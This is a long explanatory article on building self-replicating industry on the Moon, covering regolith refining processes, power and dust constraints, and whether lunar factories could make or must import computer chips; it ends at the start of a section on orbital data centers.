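SpaceX has announced the most ambitious plan for lunar industry. Its stock-market prospectus describes factories that would build AI satellites mostly from lunar material. According to Interlune (2026), a company that also hopes to mine the Moon, the factories would import only higher-value components such as chips. SpaceX says it believes a lunar presence will make "terawatt-scale" yearly growth in AI computing possible (City AM, *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*). On the August call with investors, Musk said robots would help build the factories, which would make solar panels and radiators. He went on to speak of reaching 1,000 or even a million times Earth's economy "in terms of intelligence launched to space" (Wall 2026, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*).

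In Metzger's sequence, a factory that makes panels and structures but imports its chips belongs to Generation 3.0. SpaceX has not described the machines that would come before it, or said what share of the factory's own parts would come from the Moon. The factory's imports would also follow a different pattern from those in Metzger's sequence. A satellite built to run AI carries far more chips than an excavator or a furnace, and every satellite needs a new set, so chip shipments would grow with output even if the factory stayed the same size.

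SpaceX wants to launch the satellites from the Moon with a mass driver, a long track of electromagnets that accelerates a payload until it leaves the surface without a rocket. The Moon suits this well because it has no air and its escape velocity is only about 2.4 kilometers per second. Reaching that speed takes only about 0.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram before losses, but supplying the power is harder. At 100 times Earth's gravity, the track would be about three kilometers long and a launch would last about 2.4 seconds, during which each tonne of payload would draw more than a gigawatt. A 1,700-kilowatt plant, like the one planned for the 1980 seed, would need almost half an hour to store the energy to launch one tonne. A satellite too delicate for such a launch could accelerate at a tenth of the rate, but the track would have to be 29 kilometers long. Building a mass driver therefore requires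 an established industry, and Musk also places it after the robots and the first factories.

SpaceX warned in the same prospectus that its orbital and lunar projects are at an early stage and may never be commercially viable. US law requires companies to list such risks, so the warning is only weak evidence of what SpaceX expects, though Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* treats it as an admission. Kovac reported that the launch business, which would have to carry the factories to the Moon, lost $542 million in the quarter Musk was presenting.

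NASA's Moon Base is closer to the outpost Metzger had in mind. Robots first explore the south pole for suitable sites. Between 2029 and 2032 the agency wants to set up power, cargo transport and communications, and after that living quarters, according to Osmonbekov. These phases prepare for industry but do not include a factory that makes machines. Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Moon Base Plan Spanning Rover to Rides* puts the potential value of the contracts at more than $11 billion. Creech expects SpaceX to deliver a pressurized rover no earlier than fiscal year 2032, and Blue Origin a habitat no earlier than 2033. If Metzger's two to four decades of construction began with that habitat in 2033, they would end between 2053 and 2073.

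One of the planned 15-tonne landers could carry Metzger's first set of machines with room to spare, and three could carry everything in the fast case. Once such landers fly regularly, the plan will still lack the machines.

Blue Origin's next step is a smaller cargo lander, Blue Moon Mark 1, which passed its tests in a giant vacuum chamber in Houston (Thompson, 2026, *Blue Origin's Lunar Lander Just Passed Its Toughest Test Yet*). It was due to fly in the fall of 2026 as the first Moon Base mission. But in late May the company's New Glenn rocket exploded on the launch pad, and repairs could take more than a year (Lapointe, 2026, *New Glenn Explosion Just Gave NASA a Headache*). NASA began to look for another rocket for the lander, while Blue Origin promised to resume flights by the end of the year (Spaceflight Now, 2026, *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers*).

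China's next lunar mission, Chang'e-7, is to survey the environment and resources of the Moon's south pole with an orbiter, a lander, a rover and a hopping probe, including in craters that sunlight never reaches (蔺, 2026, *China prepares to launch Chang'e-7 lunar probe*). The results would matter for Metzger's plan, which needs polar ice to make plastics and rubber. But the mission missed its launch window in August because it did not meet the conditions for launch, according to Xinhua's *China's Chang'e-7 launch will not proceed in planned window this year* (2026). It will now fly in 2027 at the earliest, according to Slashdot's *China Delays Ambitious Chang'e 7 Lunar Mission Until 2027* (2026).

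Few private landers have reached the lunar surface, and all that did so before 2025 crashed or tipped over (Space Daily, 2026, *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025 either crashed*). In March 2025 Firefly's Blue Ghost landed upright, operated through 346 hours of daylight and lost power after sunset. Another Blue Ghost, bound for the south pole in 2029, has just passed its critical design review (Dinner, 2026, *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*). Griffin, another private lander, had completed a series of tests by October 2026 but had not yet flown (Gohd, 2026, *Private Griffin moon lander gets put to the test*). In June 2026 NASA ordered four more robotic landings from three companies for about $600 million (Kovac, 2026, *NASA unveils four new missions to help make its ambitious moon base*). No lander has yet made metal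 or machine parts from lunar soil.

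## Making metal, oxygen and solar cells from lunar soil

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has spent about a decade designing a machine that would make its own metal and parts on the Moon. Ellery designs around the materials the soil can supply and accepts the crude technology that results. *The Machine to End All Machines* (2018) describes a tracked rover of about 10 tonnes, a tenth of the mass of the 1980 seed. The rover carries digging tools, a solar furnace, a chemical plant, 3D printers and a robot arm.

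### Printing a machine from about twenty materials

Ellery's list has about twenty materials. Iron and steel form the structure, glass and ceramics insulate, silicone plastic replaces rubber, and tungsten is used for parts that get very hot. The list has no copper, so the wires are nickel or kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. Nickel conducts electricity only about a quarter as well as copper, which makes motors heavier or hotter. The list also leaves out computer chips, which Ellery would replace with vacuum tubes.

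The factory uses 3D printing as its general method of construction, since a few versatile machines can replace many specialized ones, leaving fewer kinds of machine to reproduce. One printer lays down melted silicone plastic, another melts metal with an electron beam, and a large lens melts ceramics with sunlight. Ellery rejects lasers because they would be hard for the factory to copy.

As in Metzger's plan, the drawback is speed. Ellery quotes 5 to 20 cubic centimeters an hour for laser-printing metal. At that rate, one printer would need 7 to 29 years to print 10 tonnes of steel. Feeding wire into an electron beam is faster, and casting parts in printed molds would also save time.

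Ellery's central argument is that a machine that can print a motor and its controls should be able to print almost any machine, because diggers, pumps, lathes and printers are all arrangements of motors. The group's early prototypes, which Ellery described in 2016, used ordinary materials from Earth. The first had printed plastic parts, whose coarse layers caused too much friction. Ellery dropped a design with quartz "fingers" because quartz is brittle. A conventional motor with a core of thin silicon steel and plastic layers worked far better, and Ellery expects to make both materials from lunar material. The group then printed the steel layers as a single piece, but the struts between them would let stray currents flow and waste power. The group also used a commercial laser printer, which the lunar design excludes. Winding the coils and assembling the motor remained separate jobs. In 2018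 Ellery reported significant progress toward a fully printed motor.

Even if a motor could be fully printed, much of the factory would remain unproven, because a refinery also needs electrodes, seals and linings made of materials that survive molten rock or salt.

### What the soil holds

Regolith, the loose soil and broken rock that covers the Moon, is about 45% oxygen by mass, nearly all of it bound to other elements. Leger, Ghaffari-Tabrizi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling energy requirements for oxygen production on the Moon*, list the main compounds in samples from the Apollo and Luna missions:

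| Compound | Share of regolith by mass |
|---|---|
| Silicon dioxide | about 45% |
| Aluminum oxide | 11–20% |
| Calcium oxide | 11–17% |
| Iron oxide | 5–20% |
| Magnesium oxide | 4–10% |
| Titanium dioxide | 0.5–8% |

The bright highlands are richer in aluminum and calcium, and the maria, the dark lava plains, are richer in iron and titanium.

Carbon makes up only about 100 parts per million of lunar soil, and hydrogen about half that. Nitrogen, chlorine and copper are also present only in traces. Ellery can design the factory without copper, but the other four elements are harder to avoid because the factory needs them in the reagents that break down the rock. The factory can reuse these reagents as long as they don't escape.

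In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery describes an industrial chain built on this principle. The paper is about traces that alien probes might have left on the Moon, but the chemistry is the same. Aluminum production starts by dissolving anorthite, the main mineral of the highlands, in hydrochloric acid. This produces aluminum chloride, calcium chloride and silica. Heating the aluminum chloride to 100°C regenerates the acid and leaves aluminum hydroxide, which becomes aluminum oxide at 400°C. Electrolysis then turns the oxide into metal, with the calcium chloride serving as the molten salt. The silica is made into glass.

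The heating step returns three quarters of the chlorine. The rest stays in the calcium chloride, and hot water at high pressure can recover it. But each kilogram of aluminum requires about 5.4 kilograms of hydrogen chloride, so a plant that loses 1% of the hydrogen chloride per cycle loses about 540 kilograms for every 10 tonnes of aluminum. Ellery would accept reagents from Earth if the factory recycles them, but not imported material that ends up in the products. Ellery also concedes that recycling is never perfect.

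Ellery adds asteroid material because the soil contains too little nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium. The alloy Kovar is 29% nickel and 17% cobalt, and tool steel needs 9 to 18% tungsten. Only about 1% of regolith comes from meteorites, so the machine would drill for the buried remains of metallic asteroids in impact basins. Carbon monoxide gas can then extract the nickel at about 55°C and normal pressure by forming a compound that later releases nearly pure nickel. Extracting iron and cobalt takes more heat and much higher pressure. Carbon-rich asteroids would supply extra carbon.

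Ellery argues that with this addition the chain reaches full closure of materials. Closure depends on rich deposits within reach of the factory, and nobody has yet drilled into one. Moving the factory to an asteroid would not help much, because different asteroids hold different resources and loose material is hard to handle in almost no gravity.

### Splitting rock into oxygen and metal

The best-studied process, hydrogen reduction, uses a single mineral, ilmenite, which contains iron, titanium and oxygen. Diggers collect soil from the maria, and electric fields sort out the ilmenite grains. A reactor heats the grains to about 900°C in hydrogen, which pulls oxygen away from the iron:

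FeTiO₃ + H₂ → Fe + TiO₂ + H₂O

The plant condenses the water and splits it with electricity. It stores the oxygen and sends the hydrogen back to the reactor.

Leger and colleagues modeled this chain from digging to storage. They estimated that producing a kilogram of liquid oxygen from soil with 10% ilmenite takes 24.3 ± 5.8 kilowatt-hours. They assumed that sorting loses about half the ilmenite and that about half of the remainder reacts. Under these assumptions, a tonne of soil yields about 2.5 kilograms of oxygen and 9 kilograms of iron, which is still mixed with titanium dioxide.

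Laboratory yields can be lower. *Physicochemical properties of lunar regolith simulant for in situ oxygen production* (2026) reports an apparent oxygen yield of 1.1% by weight for ilmenite, although pure ilmenite would release 10.5% if all its iron oxide reacted. The model also leaves out hydrogen leaks. Tomaswick (2026) points out in *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing* that the lost hydrogen would have to be continually replaced from Earth. According to the review *Lunar Resources* (2014), the process is likely to be viable only in titanium-rich maria.

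Molten regolith electrolysis works on soil from anywhere on the Moon. A reactor melts the soil at about 1,600°C and passes a current through it. Oxygen bubbles off at the anode, the positive electrode, and metals and silicon collect at the cathode, the negative electrode.

*Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production* (Toro Medina, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. In late 2024, NASA and a Houston company, also called Lunar Resources, filled a reactor inside a vacuum chamber with 25 kilograms of simulant, an imitation of regolith made on Earth. They heated it to about 1,400°C over two days, then applied 45 volts and 210 amperes for nine hours, which raised the temperature above 1,700°C. The reactor released 575 grams of oxygen, about a twentieth of what the simulant contained. The gas was up to 80% oxygen by volume.

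Toro Medina and colleagues report an efficiency equivalent to about 100 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of oxygen, but multiplying voltage, current and time gives nearly 150. Neither figure includes the two days of heating. Essentially all the current went into releasing oxygen. Each oxygen molecule forms when four electrons are removed, so 210 amperes can release at most about 565 grams in nine hours, which matches the measured amount within rounding. Most of the voltage was wasted, because splitting the oxides takes only a few volts and the other forty or so produced heat. A larger reactor should need much less energy per kilogram because it has less surface for its volume and loses heat more slowly.

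The test provides less evidence about making metal. The reduced metal stayed in the solidified melt, and Meier and colleagues found niobium from the anode in a sample of it, so the anode had begun to wear away and contaminate the product after a single run. The team left three tasks for future work: reusing the reactor, feeding it continuously and removing its products.

Blue Origin's Blue Alchemist project aims to separate the metals as well. Marks (2026) explains in *From moon dust to moon colonies* that each oxide breaks up at a different voltage, so the operators plan to raise the voltage in steps and draw off iron, then silicon, then aluminum. Glass is a by-product. The silicon would become solar cells, and aluminum or calcium would carry the current. Calcium is useless for wiring on Earth because it reacts with air at once, but it conducts well in a vacuum.

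Blue Origin made a working solar cell from lunar soil simulant in 2023. NASA awarded the project $34.7 million and passed its design in a critical review in September 2025. The company planned a 2026 demonstration in large vacuum chambers that would turn simulant into a solar cell without human help. Blue Origin's *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent and Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure* describes silicon pure enough for efficient cells, but gives no figures for purity, output or energy use. The 2023 cell is good evidence that the chemistry can work, but without such figures nobody outside the company can tell how quickly a plant could produce its own mass in products.

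European groups have concentrated on molten salt electrolysis, which needs less heat. The solid oxide sits in a bath of molten salt, usually calcium chloride. A current draws the oxygen out of the solid and through the salt to the anode, leaving metal behind. *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024) describes a test in which the version owned by the British company Metalysis recovered 96% of the oxygen in a simulant at about 950°C. A carbon anode burns away as oxygen reaches it, so Ellery's chain turns the resulting carbon dioxide into methane, then splits the methane at 1,400°C to get carbon for new anodes.

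The Airbus version, ROXY, instead uses a ceramic membrane that lets only oxygen through, and runs at 850°C. *Economic Analysis of a ROXY Pilot Plant Supporting Early Lunar Mission Architectures* (2026), which Airbus funded, presents a design for a 1,172-kilogram pilot plant that would turn 2,310 kilograms of soil a year into 1,155 kilograms each of oxygen and metal. Existing ROXY equipment produces a thousand to ten thousand times less. The metal is a mixture that the study calls a "mongrel alloy", and another plant would have to separate it.

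Some equipment that makes only oxygen is closer to flight. Haggerty reports that a Sierra Space reactor, which uses carbon to remove oxygen from hot regolith, reached level 6 on NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale after tests in a thermal vacuum chamber. ROXY is at level 3 or 4.

All of these tests used simulants or minerals on Earth. Leger and colleagues note that transport is the only step in their chain that anyone has demonstrated on the Moon. MOXIE, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover, is the only oxygen plant that has worked on another world. It made 122 grams of oxygen on Mars between 2021 and 2023. But according to the website Space Odyssey Hub, MOXIE split carbon dioxide from the Martian air, so it did not have to dig, melt rock or handle metal.

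### The energy to refine a seed's own mass

Suppose a 100-tonne seed must refine 100 tonnes of metal in a year to copy itself. The table converts the figures above into energy per kilogram of metal, then into the power the seed would need. For molten regolith, it assumes that every element except oxygen becomes usable metal or silicon.

| Process | Basis | Energy per kg of metal | Power, running all year | Power, running half the time |
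|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen reduction | Model | 7 kWh (iron only) | 80 kW | 160 kW |
| Molten salt (ROXY) | Paper design | 39 kWh | 450 kW | 900 kW |
| Molten regolith | 25 kg test, without preheating | 85–120 kWh | 1,000–1,400 kW | 1,900–2,800 kW |

Hydrogen reduction appears to need little energy, but it would take about 11,000 tonnes of soil, nearly three times what the mining robots planned in 1980 were to dig in a year. It also yields no aluminum or silicon. The molten regolith figure comes from a small, leaky reactor and is probably far too high for a large one. None of the figures includes the energy needed to separate mixed metals or shape them into parts.

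The 1,700 kilowatts planned for the 1980 seed would supply enough energy to refine the seed's own mass by the molten salt process in about 96 days of sunshine. Ellery's 2025 paper assumes two megawatts for a 20-tonne factory module, six times as much power per tonne, which is enough to refine the module's own mass in 16 days. Refining energy therefore does not rule out a doubling time of a year or less, leaving aside the energy needed to make the power plant itself.

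The mass of the refinery is a tighter limit. Refining 100 tonnes a year would take 87 ROXY pilot plants, which together weigh about 102 tonnes. A seed made only of these plants would need about a year just to make the metal for its copy. If refineries made up a third of the seed, it would need about three years. Larger plants would probably weigh less per kilogram of output, especially since robots account for 40% of the pilot plant's mass. Running at night could almost double the output, if the factory had power then.

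### Two weeks without sunlight

Away from the poles, night on the Moon lasts about 354 hours. Running the molten salt process at 450 kilowatts through the night takes 159,000 kilowatt-hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the batteries to store that energy would weigh about 800 tonnes, eight times as much as the seed.

Fuel cells are lighter. By day, solar power splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and at night the cells recombine them. At 60% efficiency, this takes about 70 tonnes of water, including 8 tonnes of hydrogen. Polar ice could supply the water, but getting that much hydrogen from ordinary soil, at 50 parts per million, would mean processing at least 160,000 tonnes. A second set of refineries would weigh about 100 tonnes, so it would be easier to double the capacity and leave it idle at night. The melts would then freeze, and the reactors would have to warm up again every month.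 The ROXY design, which runs only by day, allows time for this.

High ground near the poles avoids most of the problem. Metzger and colleagues assumed sunlight there about 70% of the time. In October, Blue Origin announced a 20-meter solar tower for the south pole, designed to produce more than 10 kilowatts (Dossett 2026, *Blue Origin unveils huge 'Power Tower' to boost solar electricity*). Szondy (2026) describes its output as nearly continuous in *Spiral solar tower promises near-continuous power for Moon bases*. A ROXY pilot plant needs about 10 kilowatts while running, so each plant would need roughly one tower.

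Dozens of towers would shade one another. At the pole the Sun never rises more than about 1.5 degrees above a level horizon, so a 20-meter tower on flat ground casts a shadow at least 760 meters long. The best-lit ridges are small, and an industry that kept doubling would soon outgrow them. The poles also have highland soil, which contains too little ilmenite for hydrogen reduction.

A fission reactor runs day and night at any site. NASA has asked companies for reactor designs that deliver 40 kilowatts and weigh less than six tonnes. At that ratio, 450 kilowatts would take up to 68 tonnes of reactors, less than a tenth of the batteries' mass. Reactors from Earth could power a seed, but every copy would need another set from Earth.

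Ellery therefore proposes building reactors from lunar material, modeled on Britain's Magnox reactors. These use natural uranium, which needs no enrichment, inside blocks of graphite. Ellery's chain could plausibly supply the magnesium and aluminum for the fuel casings, but graphite and uranium are much harder to obtain. With carbon at 100 parts per million, a tonne of graphite requires 10,000 tonnes of soil. Uranium averages 0.3 parts per million and reaches about 2 in the richest large region, so a tonne requires at least 500,000 tonnes of soil. Digging that much would take 125 years at the 1980 factory's rate.

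Thorium is several times more common than uranium, but it becomes fuel only after absorbing neutrons from another source. Some lunar minerals contain almost 4% uranium, and a rich enough deposit would change these calculations, but a factory that depended on such deposits could grow only where they exist.

### Dust, vacuum and wear

Lunar dust grains are sharp because no wind or water has rounded them. On the Apollo missions, dust scratched astronauts' visors, clogged joints and wore through the outer fabric of their suits within days. Dust is a problem for all lunar machines, and Ellery set it aside in the 2016 paper for that reason, but wear matters more for a machine that has to make its own spare parts.

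Lunar dust also contains tiny grains of iron, which make it respond to magnets. Ellery wants to heat the soil with microwaves, which act strongly on iron. But the iron could also draw dust toward the magnetic fields of the motors, on which the whole design depends. Ellery's 2025 chain includes a magnetic fluid for seals, which are one way to keep dust out of moving joints.

The Moon's natural vacuum suits electron-beam printers, which need one, but oil lubricants tend to evaporate in it and bare metal surfaces can weld together. Ellery's 2018 list of lubricants consists of silicone oils and water. The 2025 paper notes that silicone oils evaporate in a high vacuum and suggests powdered talc, which the factory could make from common minerals and water.

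Parts without moving surfaces wear out too. Temperature swings between about 120°C and −133°C strain joints as materials expand and shrink. Marks reports Blue Origin's calculation that radiation would destroy solar cells within a few tens of days if they had no glass covers. A factory therefore has to produce good glass before it can rely on its own panels.

The ROXY study is unusual in giving a figure for replacement parts. The pilot plant uses up 115 kilograms of them a year, about a tenth of its own mass, and most of that is electrode assemblies. The 87 plants that refine 100 tonnes of metal a year would therefore need 10 tonnes of parts from Earth annually, as much as the 1980 team was willing to import for an entire copy of its factory. Making the parts on the Moon would require yttrium and zirconium for the membranes, neither of which is on Ellery's list.

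## Making computer chips away from Earth

A lunar factory that made all its own metal, glass and solar cells would still need computer chips, which take more machines, materials and suppliers to make than any other part.

### What a chip factory needs

A chip is a small piece of silicon that can carry billions of transistors, or electronic switches, and the wires between them. A factory builds chips in layers on a wafer, a thin disk of very pure silicon. For each layer, it coats the wafer with photoresist, a liquid that becomes easier or harder to wash off where light hits it. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. A wash removes the parts of the coating that come off easily, and gases then etch the bare silicon or add material to it.

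Making an advanced chip takes over 4,000 steps, according to *Each EUV chipmaking tool consumes as much power as a small city* (Tom's Hardware). If each step worked 99.9% of the time and a single failure ruined the chip, fewer than 2% of chips would work. At 99.99%, about two thirds would.

The finest chip patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML explains in *Our business strategy* that its machines produce this light by firing a laser at droplets of tin 60,000 times a second, which turns each droplet into a glowing plasma. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine works in a near vacuum and guides the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 layers and reflects at most 70% of the light. The newsletter writer Winston counts about eleven reflections, after which no more than 2% of the light is left. According to ASML's *Mechanics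 & mechatronics*, sensors track the moving parts' positions to within 60 picometers, less than the width of a silicon atom.

ASML is the only company that makes EUV lithography machines. Its EXE:5200B weighs 150 tonnes, 1.5 times as much as the entire 1980 seed, and costs about $380 million. It arrives in 250 crates, and 250 engineers take six months to assemble it, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* reports that an EUV machine has over 100,000 components. The newest type draws up to 1,400 kilowatts, according to eeNews Europe's *Power is next challenge for EUV lithography*. That would use most of the 1,700 kilowatts planned for the 1980 seed.

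A whole factory needs far more power than a single EUV machine. The industry analysts TechInsights expect 59 factories to use EUV by the end of 2030 and to consume about 54,000 gigawatt-hours a year. That is roughly 100 megawatts per factory, or the output of half a square kilometer of solar panels with the Sun overhead. EUV machines use about 11% of this power, enough to run eight of the largest, which would together weigh 1,200 tonnes. The factory would also need hundreds of other machines. *Shining brighter* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that a US project is investigating a laser that could make the EUV light source ten times more efficient, but this would not reduce the other 89% of the factory's power use.

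The factory also needs a constant supply of very pure chemicals. It rinses wafers with thousands of tonnes of purified water a day, and a lunar plant would have to recycle nearly all of it. Photoresists contain carbon, and many of the gases contain fluorine, chlorine or nitrogen. All of these elements are scarce in lunar soil.

ASML buys about 80% of the materials and parts for its lithography machines. Winston reports that the company has 5,100 suppliers, and that only one supplier is qualified for each of the hardest parts. The machines also contain many sensors and motors that need chips, so a chip factory cannot copy itself until it can make those chips too. Metzger and colleagues, who want lithography machines on the Moon, expect robots eventually to build them as easily as people do on Earth, but they are difficult to build even on Earth.

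### Semiconductor experiments in orbit

Several companies want to make semiconductors in space, but they are working on crystals and wafers rather than finished chips. On July 5, 2026, the Washington startup Besxar sent up two canisters about the size of microwave ovens on the first stage of a Falcon 9 that was launching Starlink satellites. Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026) describes the canisters as test beds for a process that would use the vacuum of space to make very pure wafers and other starting materials for chips.

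The flight lasted about 11 minutes and reached an altitude of 114 kilometers, according to Semiconductor Today's *Besxar completes inaugural flight with SpaceX*. The canisters carried wafers of silicon, sapphire, gallium arsenide and other materials, all made on Earth. The flight tested whether the canisters would let in the vacuum, keep out contamination and bring the wafers back whole. They did, although one had trouble recording data. Besxar has 11 more flights under contract and has raised $14.7 million, about 4% of the price of one EXE:5200B lithography machine.

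The Welsh company Space Forge aims to use microgravity to make materials for radio and power electronics (Compound Semiconductor, *Space Forge assessed 'awardable' for DARPA marketplace*). In August it signed a research agreement in Texas, a first step towards a plant that would process such materials on the ground (Semiconductor Today, *Space Forge selects Texas A&M University System as manufacturing base*). Another company, Elethron, has reserved room for an automatic crystal-growing system on Starlab, a planned commercial space station (Semiconductor Today, *Starlab secures payload reservation from Elethron*).

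If all three succeed, they will move the first stage of chip making into orbit. Factories on Earth would still carry out the thousands of steps that follow. The July flight did not test the first stage, since it made no new material.

### Importing chips

The simplest solution is to keep buying chips from Earth. An AI server with eight chips costs about $275,000 and performs about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server of this class, weighs about 130 kilograms. The table compares the cost of launching one with its price, using Metzger's estimate that each kilogram landed on the Moon requires four kilograms in low Earth orbit.

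| Cargo and destination | At $1,500 per kg | At $100 per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Whole server, low Earth orbit | $195,000 (71% of its price) | $13,000 (5%) |
| Whole server, Moon | $780,000 (284%) | $52,000 (19%) |
| 10 kg of chips and circuit boards, Moon | $60,000 (22%) | $4,000 (1.5%) |

The last row assumes that a lunar factory makes the case, heat sinks and other heavy parts, and uses a guess of 10 kilograms for the rest. All the figures exclude the lander and the power and cooling the server needs once it arrives.

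With imported chips, a lunar factory could run the same AI as a data center on Earth. Rough estimates put the computing power of a human brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, though the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. By that estimate, one server could control about 30 robots as capable as people. Metzger's first set of machines includes three humanoid robots in 7.7 tonnes of machinery, so one server for every 100 tonnes is a reasonable starting point.

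At that rate, ten doublings of a 100-tonne seed would take 1,023 servers. They would cost $281 million and weigh 133 tonnes, enough to fill nine cargo landings. The next ten doublings would take about a million more servers and cost $288 billion. By then the industry would weigh about 105 million tonnes, and its owner could probably buy the servers if Earth's factories could make enough.

Importing electronics from Earth looks less attractive for a very small machine. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a 70-kilogram probe that would copy itself from asteroid material. It would print parts from a clay of metal powder and organic binder, then bake them until the metal fuses. Borgue and Hein rejected printing the electronics and solar cells because the printers for these weigh more than 100 kilograms, more than the entire probe. The first probe would therefore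 carry a stock of both for its descendants, and copying would end when the stock ran out.

Each probe makes 47 kilograms of its copy and takes the other 23 from the stock, so closure is about 67%, which Borgue and Hein round up to 70%. The true share is probably lower, because the 47 kilograms include the complete mining and printing equipment, even though the paper lists that equipment's wiring and electrical parts among the things to bring from Earth.

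An ordinary probe, with no mining or printing equipment, would weigh 25 kilograms, only two more than the imports needed for each copy. Borgue and Hein expect self-copying to be worthwhile for missions of more than about a dozen probes. At these masses, however, it would take about 24 probes to offset the 47 extra kilograms the first one carries.

### Making older chips

A factory that has to make its own chips could make coarser ones. Older lithography machines use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and can print features down to about 30 nanometers, compared with 13 for the first EUV machines (Middleton 2024, *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*). Ordinary lenses can focus this light, so the machine doesn't need exploding tin or EUV mirrors. An electron beam can also draw circuits directly on a wafer. This would suit a factory that already prints metal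 with electron beams, but drawing point by point is slow.

Spacecraft chips give an idea of what older technology can do. ESA's *Integrated circuits on silicon wafer* (2014) describes a 20-centimeter wafer with 35 copies of each of five chips. Each chip has up to about ten million transistors, roughly as many as a desktop processor from 1999. Chips like these could easily control an excavator, a furnace or a robot arm.

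Running an advanced AI on chips like ESA's would be much harder, but probably not impossible. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, the same number as 8,000 ESA chips combined. A simple circuit that multiplies and adds small numbers takes a few thousand transistors, so a ten-million-transistor chip designed for AI could hold about a thousand of them. At 100 million steps a second, the chip would perform about 2 × 10¹¹ operations a second. Five thousand of these chips would match the rough estimate for a human brain, and they would fit on 29 wafers. If they used a hundred times as much energy per operation as a modern server, which draws about 12 kilowatts, the 5,000 chips would draw about 40 kilowatts.

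Memory would take up more room. Memory chips sold around 2000 held about 256 million bits each. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill about 30,000 of them. If these memory chips were the same size as the ESA chips, processors and memory together would take about 200 wafers. Passing data between so many chips quickly enough would be a serious problem, and nobody has built such a computer for AI. But the estimate suggests that an AI could run on chips made without EUV, if it could work with far less computing power than a data center on Earth offers.

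Coarser chips still require pure silicon, photoresist, clean rooms and many precise machines. The 1980 team allowed only three to seven tonnes for its electronics plant and did not show how the factory would build a copy of that plant. Better AI might simplify the process, since an AI that needed only crude chips could design the factory around the available materials.

### Computing without chips

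Instead of chips, Ellery proposes vacuum tubes, which control electric current inside an airless bulb. They need only glass, tungsten, nickel and kovar, all on Ellery's list of materials. The tubes would form analog neural networks, which use voltages in place of stored numbers. Engineers would train the networks beforehand, and a 3D printer would print each one as a physical circuit. To change the program, the factory would print a new circuit.

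Ellery's group built a circuit with two artificial neurons that steered a small rover around obstacles on a desktop. The group had not yet printed a vacuum tube, so this tested the circuit design, not whether the factory could make it. Ellery also argues that neural networks grow slowly as tasks become more complex, while conventional processors grow exponentially. Avoiding obstacles with two neurons is very weak evidence that tubes could handle chemical processing or assembly.

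Vacuum tubes are far too large for advanced AI. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes, weighed 27 tonnes and performed 5,000 additions a second. An analog network would use tubes more efficiently, because the connections between neurons can be resistors. But at a tenth of a gram each, a trillion resistors would weigh 100,000 tonnes, a thousand times as much as the 1980 seed.

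Vacuum tubes would be more useful alongside imported chips. A few servers could do the planning and send instructions by radio to machines with simple tube circuits, so new excavators and furnaces would need no chips of their own. The servers would still have to come from Earth.

### Would chips limit fast growth?

People who expect a fully automated economy to grow very fast disagree about whether chips would hold it back. Some think chips could be the main bottleneck, because chip making is extremely complex and has long lead times. They doubt that even a huge increase in spending could double advanced production every year with current technology. The problem might appear only after several doublings, once the industry had used up its spare capacity. According to Winston, ASML delivered just 48 EUV machines in 2025, which supports their view.

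Others reply that chips make up a small share of the machinery and buildings such an economy needs. If the rough estimate for the brain is right, one server can do the work of more than a hundred people working ordinary hours. It would pay for itself in about a week, so buyers could pay far more for chips than they do now. They also argue that an industry can make up for long lead times by starting more production earlier. If a lithography machine takes 18 months to build and install while demand doubles every year, manufacturers have to start about 2.8 times as many machines as current demand requires. Coarser chips would also be easier to scale up than the most advanced ones.

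The main question is how quickly new suppliers could learn to make the hardest parts, and more money may not speed that up much. ASML's EUV light source took eight years to go from one watt in a prototype to the 250 watts that volume production needed. Copying a working machine should be faster, though, because ASML had to invent the technology. On Earth, chips therefore seem more likely to slow the first few doublings than to prevent growth for long.

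The argument from chips' small share of the total is much weaker for a seed on the Moon. Earth already has chip factories and can expand them along with everything else, while a lunar industry starts with none. An advanced factory would weigh well over a thousand tonnes before it made its first chip, which is too much for a small industry to include.

Making chips away from Earth matters only once the supply from Earth stops. Until then, a 100-tonne seed that imports one server per copy has 99.87% closure, and its owner would gain very little by shipping a chip factory.

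A stockpile would only postpone the problem. Ten tonnes of complete servers would be enough for 7,700 tonnes of machinery, or about six doublings of a 100-tonne seed. Ten tonnes of bare chips and circuit boards, at 10 kilograms a set, would allow about ten doublings. Replacing failed chips would also use up some of the stock. An industry that expected to lose its supplier would do better to use those doublings to build a factory for coarse chips.

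## Data centers in orbit: power, cooling, radiation and repair

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites, that runs AI chips on solar power. Its owner doesn't have to make chips in space, because they are launched from Earth along with everything else. Closure is therefore zero, and a fleet can double only as fast as factories and rockets on Earth allow. But the companies now planning orbital data centers have to work out how to keep chips powered, cool and working for years, and any later space industry that imports chips will have to do the same.

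### What has flown

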